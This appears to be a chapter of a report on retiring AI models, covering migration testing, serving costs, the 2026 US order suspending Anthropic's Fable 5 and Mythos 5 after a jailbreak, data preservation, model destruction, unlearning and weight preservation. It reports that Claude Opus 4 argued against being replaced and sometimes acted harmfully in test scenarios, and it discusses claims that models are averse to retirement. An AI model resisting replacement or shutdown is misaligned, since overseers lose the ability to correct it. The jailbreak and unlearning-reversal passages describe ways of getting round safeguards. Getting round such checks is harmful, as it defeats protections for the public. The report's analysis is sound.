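If the 40 new errors had been spread evenly, only about four would have been in cancer letters, too few to distinguish a real decline from chance. Larkfield should therefore add several hundred extra cancer letters to the test and report their result separately. Before it sees any results, it should also set limits on cost, response time and the decline it will accept in that group.

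Each letter needs more than one run, because a model can answer the same letter differently each time. In Xu and Wu's nine comparisons, single runs would have shown 175 answers changing from right to wrong. Only 87 of these were reliable regressions, and eight were on questions where the new model was reliably better. Single runs would also have missed more than half of the 202 reliable regressions. Larkfield should run every cancer letter, and every other letter whose result changed, at least ten times on each model.

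Larkfield can then rewrite the prompt, try a different model, or have nurses sort letters that mention cancer symptoms while the new model sorts the rest. If it rewrites the prompt to fix the 40 errors, it needs fresh cancer letters for the next test, because the new wording may work only on those 40. It can keep using the old model until the shutdown date, but if St Anne's takes six weeks to approve a change, 60 days' notice leaves 18 days for all of this work.

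### What it costs to keep an old model running

Leaving an old model on is expensive even when few customers use it, because the provider has to keep the weights loaded in the memory of expensive chips to answer requests promptly. Suppose one copy of a model needs eight chips, and the provider runs two copies in each of three regions in case one fails. At 2 dollars an hour for each of the 48 chips, this costs about 841,000 dollars a year. If customers pay 10 dollars per million tokens, they have to use about 230 million tokens a day to cover it. If use falls to 100 million tokens a day, the provider loses about 476,000 dollars a year before paying staff, and it can't use those chips for a newer model.

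These figures are invented, but Anthropic does give capacity as its reason for retiring models. Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users in September 2026, also to save capacity, and said it was not retiring them. Forty-five days later, it announced that it would retire two of the three main ones. OpenAI said it was shutting down models in 2026 to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models, according to an email that a customer posted as *Deprecation notice*.

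Old models also take up engineers' time, since each change to the filters or the server software has to be tested on every model still in service. And they keep their old weaknesses, so someone who wants help with a crime can pick the least protected model available. The provider can add filters around an old model, but retraining it may change the behaviour that customers kept using it for.

Retiring a model has drawbacks beyond the work of migration. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose the ability to compare old models with new ones. An old model kept ready can also serve as a fallback if its successor fails.

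One compromise is to charge customers who need more time. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. AWS offers a period of extended access to models launched before September 2026, at a price the model's maker sets. According to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has cost $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens under this arrangement since December 2025. That is 50% more than Google now charges for Gemini 4 Carbon, a far newer model, but Larkfield might willingly pay it for three months while it repairs its prompt.

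## Complying with a government order to withdraw

A provider that chooses to retire a model can give customers months to prepare, but a government order may leave the provider only hours to comply. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By about ten that evening, three days after releasing them, Anthropic had switched both off for all customers worldwide.

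### From a test report to a shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

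Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

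Officials told Axios that they spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials recall that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to removing the model. The accounts differ in tone and timing, but in all of them the government wanted the model withdrawn immediately and Anthropic wanted to see the evidence first. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

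### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter required a licence before Anthropic could supply either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Export controls normally restrict what leaves a country, but American rules also cover "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The order therefore barred Anthropic's own foreign employees, or a German engineer working in California, from using either model. Americans at home could still legally use both.

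Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. An IP address indicates a user's rough location but not their citizenship. Even a passport check would not have been enough, because export rules do not count US permanent residents as foreign persons. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that Anthropic had protected users' privacy by not collecting their nationality, which left it unable to comply selectively.

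Anthropic also did not deal directly with everyone who used the models. Forrester's *Total Recall* notes that companies that resold them would have needed the same checks. Those companies' customers would have needed them too. A firm like Larkfield would have had to know the nationality of every clerk who sent a letter to the model. A mistake could have brought criminal penalties.

The government also seems to have wanted a complete shutdown. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Amodei called Lutnick after reading the letter and realising that it effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, a working nationality check would have let Anthropic obey the order while defeating its purpose.

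### The dispute about the danger

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials said the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that they had "proof". One told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Anthropic had not taken seriously the requests to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused a fix.

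The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 that would get Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

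Anthropic replied the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describing the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In a later account, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It said every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

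Anthropic had an interest in this result, but its claim is specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could check it. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic gave the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Fox Business carried the opposite claim, that the workaround opened the model's full hacking abilities, but gave no test results. Weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers asked for, as Anthropic's comparison showed, but the same workaround might still get more out of a stronger model.

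The two sides also disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. An official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said at launch that one was possible, and it argued that no provider can prevent every jailbreak. It aimed to make most jailbreaks narrow, so that each unlocks only one behaviour, and to make a universal jailbreak very hard to find. A government that withdraws models over any narrow jailbreak would have to withdraw every model, so it needs a way to measure how serious a jailbreak is.

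### What customers fell back on

Anthropic's older models kept running, including Opus 4.8, which became the usual fallback. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service told customers Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models in all regions. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, but kept the other Claude models available (GitHub, 2026).

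Pingoru's *Claude Fable 5 unavailable* (2026) reproduces a notice from the web-hosting company Netlify that requests to Fable 5 through its service were failing. Netlify marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before the model returned. In *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, the software company Cosmic told customers that any work it had automatically rerouted to Opus 4.8 would stay there until they switched it back. Customers who missed that message could have kept using the older model without knowing it.

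Security teams had the strongest complaint. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes companies that had been using Mythos to find their own vulnerabilities before attackers did. More than a hundred executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the ban. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a British member of parliament as saying that British hospitals had been piloting the model.

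These complaints and outage notices don't measure how much work customers lost. Forrester judged the immediate effect on businesses to be small, as did Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, because few had built anything important on a three-day-old model. The same order would have done far more damage a year after launch.

Gartner advises customers to choose their own fallback for each task rather than accept the provider's default. They should pause any task that cannot tolerate a drop in quality or a change in safety behaviour. Larkfield could run its cancer-letter test on an older model in advance and rely on nurses if that model fails.

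Contracts may offer customers little help. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the 18 days of controls lasted longer than the outages for which contracts usually give a credit, but not as long as those that may allow a customer to end the contract. It recommends remedies that increase with the length of a suspension, starting with notice and reduced fees, then help with migration, and finally a right to terminate.

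### How access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, told the company its changes were not good enough.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and access began returning the next day.

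Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, users see a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so a company that had tested its product on Fable 5 in June had good reason to test it again in July.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick named. The company agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised government evaluators early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised to report significant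 jailbreaks quickly and to supply staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. Officials evidently disagreed, so a shared scale will settle such disputes only if both sides also accept the tests used to set the scores.

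Lutnick kept the power to bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter included no criteria for doing so and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### Removing Claude from government systems

A few months earlier, the US government had begun removing Claude from its systems. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In early March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also barred defence contractors from using its models in government work.

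Trump gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase Claude out. That March, Reuters reported that some military users were reluctant to give it up and expected replacing it to be slow. Contractors had built Claude into larger systems, and a replacement needs a new security approval as well as the usual work of switching models. The six-month period also weakens the claim that Claude was an urgent danger, since the government chose to keep using it rather than go without.

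Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's two supply-chain designations, which were made under different laws. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that in August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

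The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A provider needs this ability in order to repair or roll back a faulty model. But a military customer may fear that the provider will use it during an operation, and may therefore prefer a copy on its own computers.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy in effect blocked access to ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, when its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the data it used to train ChatGPT and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and left the service running elsewhere. Gartner nonetheless calls the Fable 5 order, issued three years later, the first time a government blocked access to a live model of this kind.

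OpenAI could do this because the order depended on people's location, not their nationality. On 11 April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order, including clearer information for users and a way to object to the use of their data. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. The written conditions let OpenAI and the public see what the company had to do, although this suspension was no shorter than Anthropic's.

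Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to measure how a sudden withdrawal affects users. They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, so part of the recovery may have come from people evading the ban. The study covers one profession and an early version of ChatGPT, when few companies had built products on it.

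### Powers to order a withdrawal

The main powers in the United States and the EU differ in whom they bind and how quickly they work.

| Legal basis | Who acts | What it allows or requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Commerce Department | A licence before foreigners get access | Used against Anthropic in June; legal reach disputed |
| US budget office memorandum M-25-21 | Each federal agency | An end to the agency's own use of high-impact AI that lacks required safeguards | Waivers possible; national security systems exempt |
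| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Repair, withdrawal, disabling or recall if the system breaks the rules | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authorities | Correction, withdrawal or recall of a system that presents a risk | In force since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
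| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 58 | Data protection authorities | A temporary or permanent ban on processing personal data | In force since 2018; used against ChatGPT in 2023 |

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department has often sent such letters to stop exports of chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but never one this broad. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

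Lawyers disagree about whether the department had the power to issue the order. According to Lawfare, the legal framework is at least plausible on its face, since export rules cover intangible technology as well as goods. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that the rules on "export" and "release" do not fit the use of a hosted model, because its weights stay on the provider's computers. The essay's argument is the stronger one in the case of ordinary chatbot use, though a chatbot's answer could itself contain controlled technical information. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left the legal question open.

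The budget office's 2025 memorandum applies to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to introduce measures such as testing before use, monitoring and human oversight. They must stop using any system without these measures unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. The rule could have covered some of the benefits algorithms described earlier, but it applies only to federal agencies, and many of those algorithms belonged to states.

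Article 20 of the EU's AI Act will put the first duty on providers. A provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the rules will have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, and tell the deployers. EU lawmakers postponed this and the Act's other high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, people harmed by such systems have to rely on other laws, including those on product safety, data protection and discrimination.

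Under Article 79, national authorities can already evaluate an AI system and then order its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. For general-purpose models such as Claude, the power belongs to the Commission. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw (in the Act's narrow sense) or recall a model. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

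The Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. EU market-surveillance rules, which the Act applies to these cases, normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. The authority can skip this step when the matter is urgent, so European law also permits a sudden order.

### Whether governments should have emergency powers

Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the reasoning for stopping access first and judging the technical merits later. An attacker with a working jailbreak could do serious damage during a week of hearings. Providers also have the same incentive as other owners to leave a profitable system running, so somebody else needs the power to stop it. Anthropic, which had just filed to sell shares to the public, agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it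 objected to the way this government had done so.

Evidence justifies suspending a model, rather than investigating while it stays on, only if the expected harm that suspension would prevent exceeds the expected benefit of leaving the model on. Suppose officials see a 5% chance that a jailbreak will let attackers cause 2 billion dollars of damage a day, and customers lose 20 million dollars a day if the model is off. The expected harm is 100 million dollars a day and the expected benefit of leaving the model on is 19 million (95% of 20 million), so officials should suspend it, even though the alarm is probably false. If attackers could do 99% of the same damage with other public models, suspension would prevent only 1 million dollars of expected harm a day, and the model should stay on.

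Anthropic's comparison with other models was therefore its most important argument, and the government could have checked it quickly by giving Amazon's requests to a few competing models. Anthropic had done its own comparison by the evening of the order. Secret intelligence may have justified going ahead anyway, but officials could have shown it to Anthropic staff with security clearance. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether the department had given the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and whether other models had the same capability (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

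The order was also broader than it needed to be, at least for Mythos 5. Anthropic knew which organisations had that model, and two weeks later the government exempted approved organisations and their foreign employees. It could have exempted them on the first day, which would have let defenders keep their best tool. Fable 5 was harder to restrict because it was open to the public, but the government could still have asked Anthropic to send all computer-security requests to Opus 4.8 during the investigation, if Anthropic could build a reliable enough filter in time.

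Public notice before a shutdown gives anyone who knows about the jailbreak time to use it. This is an argument against public notice, but it does not justify withholding the reasons for the order from the provider or leaving customers without instructions afterwards. A provider can prepare by keeping a list of its resellers, an error message that software can read and that explains why requests are failing, and a fallback model that customers have already been able to test.

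An emergency order should also expire after a few days unless a named official renews it with written evidence and states what the provider must do to end it. A short limit would still let officials act on a Friday night, but they would have to defend the decision the following week. The June order had no end date, and its author decided when to lift it.

Such orders can also make future dangers harder to find. A cyber-law expert told Bloomberg Government that developers may stop cooperating voluntarily with government testers if they think the results are wrong and the response is drastic. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing a partner's model, and the partner lost 18 days of sales as a result of their report. The next company to find a jailbreak may be more careful about whom it tells, although a competitor of the developer may be eager to report one.

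## Handling data, records and model weights after shutdown

Once a system is off, its owner still has the personal data that went into it, logs of its outputs and sometimes the model's weights. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it and gives people a right to have it erased, and many companies make similar promises to their users. But an employer that has erased a faulty hiring tool's scores can't find the applicants the tool rejected, and a family suing over a chatbot's advice needs the conversations. The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim, and people who need data for their own claims can ask the organisation to keep it.

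### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. But OpenAI promises to remove a conversation from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it.

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not said whether it would keep them without a court order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

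OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) called this a sweeping demand that conflicted with its promises to users. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, but not ChatGPT's business and university editions or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose requests OpenAI never logs. OpenAI stored the data separately and gave access only to a small legal and security team. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he accepted the inference that some users delete conversations because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

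*New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) explains that the two sides later agreed to narrow the order. OpenAI's general duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. It still had to retain data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and keep preserving data from certain listed accounts. In October the company said it still held user data from April to September. A conversation that a user in Chicago deleted that June could therefore still have been in OpenAI's storage months later, whereas OpenAI no longer had to keep one deleted by a user in Paris.

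Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she saw no remaining privacy risk that would justify withholding them. In March 2026 she ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

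The publishers and OpenAI disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the preservation order. In July the publishers, filing together as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to penalise the company. They allege that it kept deleting logs after the order, and that it had to replace more than a million of the 20 million conversations in the agreed sample because the originals were gone. They also say OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, which Wang had called unusable. An OpenAI spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*).

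Replacing even 5% of a sample can bias the result if people delete some kinds of conversation more than others. Suppose 1% of the conversations that users keep reproduce a news article, and 5% of those they delete do. A sample with 95% kept and 5% deleted conversations would have a rate of 1.2% (95% of 1% plus 5% of 5%). If kept conversations replace all the deleted ones, the rate falls to 1%, which understates the copying by a sixth.

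OpenAI told the court in January 2025 that it had no existing way to preserve only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' content. The publishers say an employee's later testimony contradicts this. Maatman and colleagues, who write for companies' lawyers, advise companies to prepare before any dispute begins by building controls that can pause deletion for one user, region or product. A company with such controls can propose a narrow order to a judge, which protects everyone else's right to delete. It should also record what preservation costs and whose privacy it affects, because it will need that information to ask for an end date to the order.

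### What to freeze first, and for how long

In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence usually begins when an organisation can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so waiting for a court order is too late. An organisation withdrawing a system because of harm should assume that the duty already applies.

Preservation should begin with the records that will disappear soonest, which usually means pausing automatic deletion and copying short-lived logs, including any that a supplier holds. OpenAI normally deletes API requests and answers from its logs after 30 days. If Larkfield sent St Anne's letters to a model on those terms and found a fault in June, the supplier would already have deleted the logs from March. Under a zero data retention agreement, the supplier would not have kept any logs at all, so Larkfield or the hospital has to keep its own record from the start.

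The organisation next needs an exact record of what was running and when: the weights or the fixed model name, the system prompt, the filters and the score that triggered action. It then needs the decision logs, which connect each output to what staff did about it. Without them, it can show that the program marked a letter as routine but not whether a nurse overruled it. It should store a hash of each file (a short code calculated from the file's contents) so it can later prove that nobody has altered the file.

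*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that a laboratory spend the first six hours securing logs, recording model versions and saving all prompts and outputs in order. Investigators would record what the model did separately from what they think it means, because the laboratory has strong reasons to settle quickly on a convenient explanation. Xiyue presents this as an early proposal and invites criticism. Six hours is ambitious for most organisations, but a hospital can secure its logs in that time if it knows which deletion jobs to pause.

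Legal minimums are a poor guide to how long to keep the records. The EU AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, once its postponed duties for those systems apply. US federal rules require private employers to keep hiring records for one year or, if someone files a discrimination charge, until it is resolved. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years. The lawsuit against Workday involves job applications going back to 2020, so an employer that had kept its logs for only six months would have almost nothing to check the claims against or use in its defense.

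A safer rule is to keep each record until the latest of three dates: the end of the legal minimum retention period, the last day an affected person could appeal or sue, and the end of any review or case already under way. For a child's medical record this can mean decades, since in many countries the time limit for a claim starts only when the child turns 18. The organisation can delete free text sooner if no claim is likely to need it, keep the score, version and decision under a code number, and store the list matching codes to names separately.

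### Orders to destroy models

If an organisation trained a model on data it should never have had, deleting only the data would let it keep the benefit. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has therefore ordered several companies to destroy the models too, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition, kept photos from closed accounts, and used customers' pictures to develop face-recognition technology that it sold to businesses. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the closed accounts' photos, the facial data it had extracted without consent, and any models it had developed with users' photos. The company, by then called Paravision, said its newest model used none of this material, so deleting the older models probably did it little harm.

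In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, a weight-management app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that WW had collected children's data without their parents' consent. WW paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its staff followed or accused customers whom the system had wrongly matched. Its 2023 settlement is best known for the five-year ban on using the technology, which Johnson and colleagues count among the few withdrawals that a regulator has imposed. The settlement also required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell outside companies to do the same. Telling outside companies matters because a deployer's vendor often holds the model.

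Regulators rely mainly on the company's word that it has complied. Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, under penalty of perjury, that it had destroyed the models. The FTC can demand further records and seek penalties for a false statement, but an outsider cannot prove that no copy survives on a backup or an engineer's laptop. A convincing statement would list every known copy with its hash, who deleted it and when, and which models the company had built from it. Before deleting anything, the company should agree with the regulator on what to preserve for other cases, because a face-recognition model could be a wrongly accused shopper's best evidence.

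The remedy is still available, though its future in the United States is uncertain. The FTC used versions of it against the doorbell-camera company Ring in 2023 and the antivirus company Avast in 2024. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the commission to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation. That December, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, a writing tool, although that order had not involved destroying a model. In Europe, the board of national data protection authorities said in December 2024 that an authority may order the erasure of a model trained unlawfully on personal data.

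All the American orders concerned fairly specialised models or data products. Destroying a general-purpose language model because of a small part of its training data would be a much heavier penalty, and would affect millions of users who had done nothing wrong. Parties to private settlements have shown similar restraint. Anthropic agreed to pay book authors 1.5 billion dollars, the largest copyright settlement so far according to O'Brien and Noveck, and to destroy its pirated book files, but it was not required to destroy its models.

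### Removing one person's data from a trained model

It would be simpler to take out only the data in question, which researchers call machine unlearning. The difficulty comes from how training works. At each step the developer's software shows the model an example and changes the weights slightly:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient(old weights, example)

Training uses the gradient to determine how to change each weight to improve the model's answer. The gradient depends on the example and the current weights. If Anna's medical record was the thousandth example, it changed the weights and therefore the gradient at every later step. Subtracting the change made at step 1,000 would leave those later effects in place. The only certain way to remove its influence is to go back to a copy of the model from before step 1,000 and repeat the rest of the training without her record. For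 a large model, that can cost millions of dollars.

A developer can plan for deletion requests before training. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their predictions by vote. With 20 equal parts, deleting one person's records from one part means retraining one model, a twentieth of the work of retraining them all. But if 20 people whose records are in random parts ask for deletion together, about 13 models will need retraining on average, and most of the saving disappears. Each model also learns from less data, which makes the method a poor fit for large language models.

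Most unlearning methods for language models adjust a trained model's weights until it stops giving the unwanted answers. Ideally, the result would be indistinguishable from a model trained without the data. In 2024 Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight methods on models that had learned from news articles and Harry Potter books. Most methods greatly reduced the models' ability to repeat the texts, but only one avoided serious leakage about which texts had been in the training data. The models also became less useful, and repeated removals degraded them further.

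Other tests found that the information was often still there. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models treated with methods designed to preserve general usefulness retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average. After quantization, a routine way of shrinking a model by storing its weights less precisely, they retained 83%, because the adjustments had been so small that rounding the weights largely erased them. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained treated models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on others that could not be worked out from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. In 2025 Zora Che and colleagues undid the effects of leading methods within 16 steps of further training.

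These researchers mostly tried to remove whole books or subjects from fairly small open models. One obscure person's record is less to remove, and a model trained on it only once may never be able to repeat it, but this is hard to prove to Anna. If the model is hosted, the provider can add a filter that blocks answers about her, which may satisfy her. However, the filter is separate from the weights, so anyone who ran an archived copy without it could still retrieve whatever the model had learned.

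### Keeping or deleting the weights

Deleting every copy of a retired model is the surest way to erase any personal data it contains. But it also prevents anyone from rerunning a disputed decision, studying the model or bringing it back if its successor fails.

In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of those it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to keep the transcripts with a report. The interviews will record any preferences the model has about future models, but Anthropic did not promise to act on them.

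Anthropic gave four reasons. The first two are that some users value a particular model and that researchers want to compare old models with new ones. The third is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no ethical way to prevent this. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement will give models less reason to resist. The fourth reason, which it calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

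A trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 produced mostly neutral answers about retirement, along with requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying subscribers can still use the model and developers can apply for access. In its interview, Opus 3 had expressed interest in sharing its "musings", so the company gave it a blog for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but do not edit them. Anthropic has made no such promise for other models, though it tells developers that it hopes to make past models available again at some point.

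The safety argument is plausible but lacks a direct test. Anthropic could run the same fictional scenarios with and without telling the model that its weights will survive, but neither announcement reports such a comparison. The interviews are also hard to interpret. Anthropic says it also addresses resistance to shutdown by training models to respond to retirement more positively, so a calm answer may reflect that training more than any preference the model had.

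Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, argues that older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and that retiring them is disrespectful. Starlight wrote on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, but without its final review. Newer models are much less averse, but Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. If both aversion and its absence count as signs of harm, asking models how they feel about retirement cannot show whether it harms them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praises Anthropic's promises as going beyond anything he has seen at other laboratories, but wants practical ways to keep some access to old models.

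Keeping a model available to users costs far more than storing its weights. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the provider stores three copies at 20 dollars per terabyte a month. Storage then costs 1,440 dollars a year, compared with 841,000 dollars in the earlier example for keeping a model ready to answer customers. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. In the discussion of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, one reader proposed running old models occasionally. Another expected this to incur most of the cost of running them permanently, with few of the benefits. The first replied that a monthly run would need very little computing, unless the old software was hard to set up. A provider can reduce that difficulty by storing the software with the weights and testing once a year that the model still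 runs.

Security is a stronger objection. A provider cannot recall a stolen weights file, and the thief can run the model without its filters. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways an attacker might gain access to a company's weights. Retirement makes some of these easier to block, because the provider can encrypt the file, remove it from every connected machine and require two people to unlock it. An old file also becomes less useful to a thief as public models improve. The danger is greatest for a powerful model that a provider has just withdrawn because people could misuse it.

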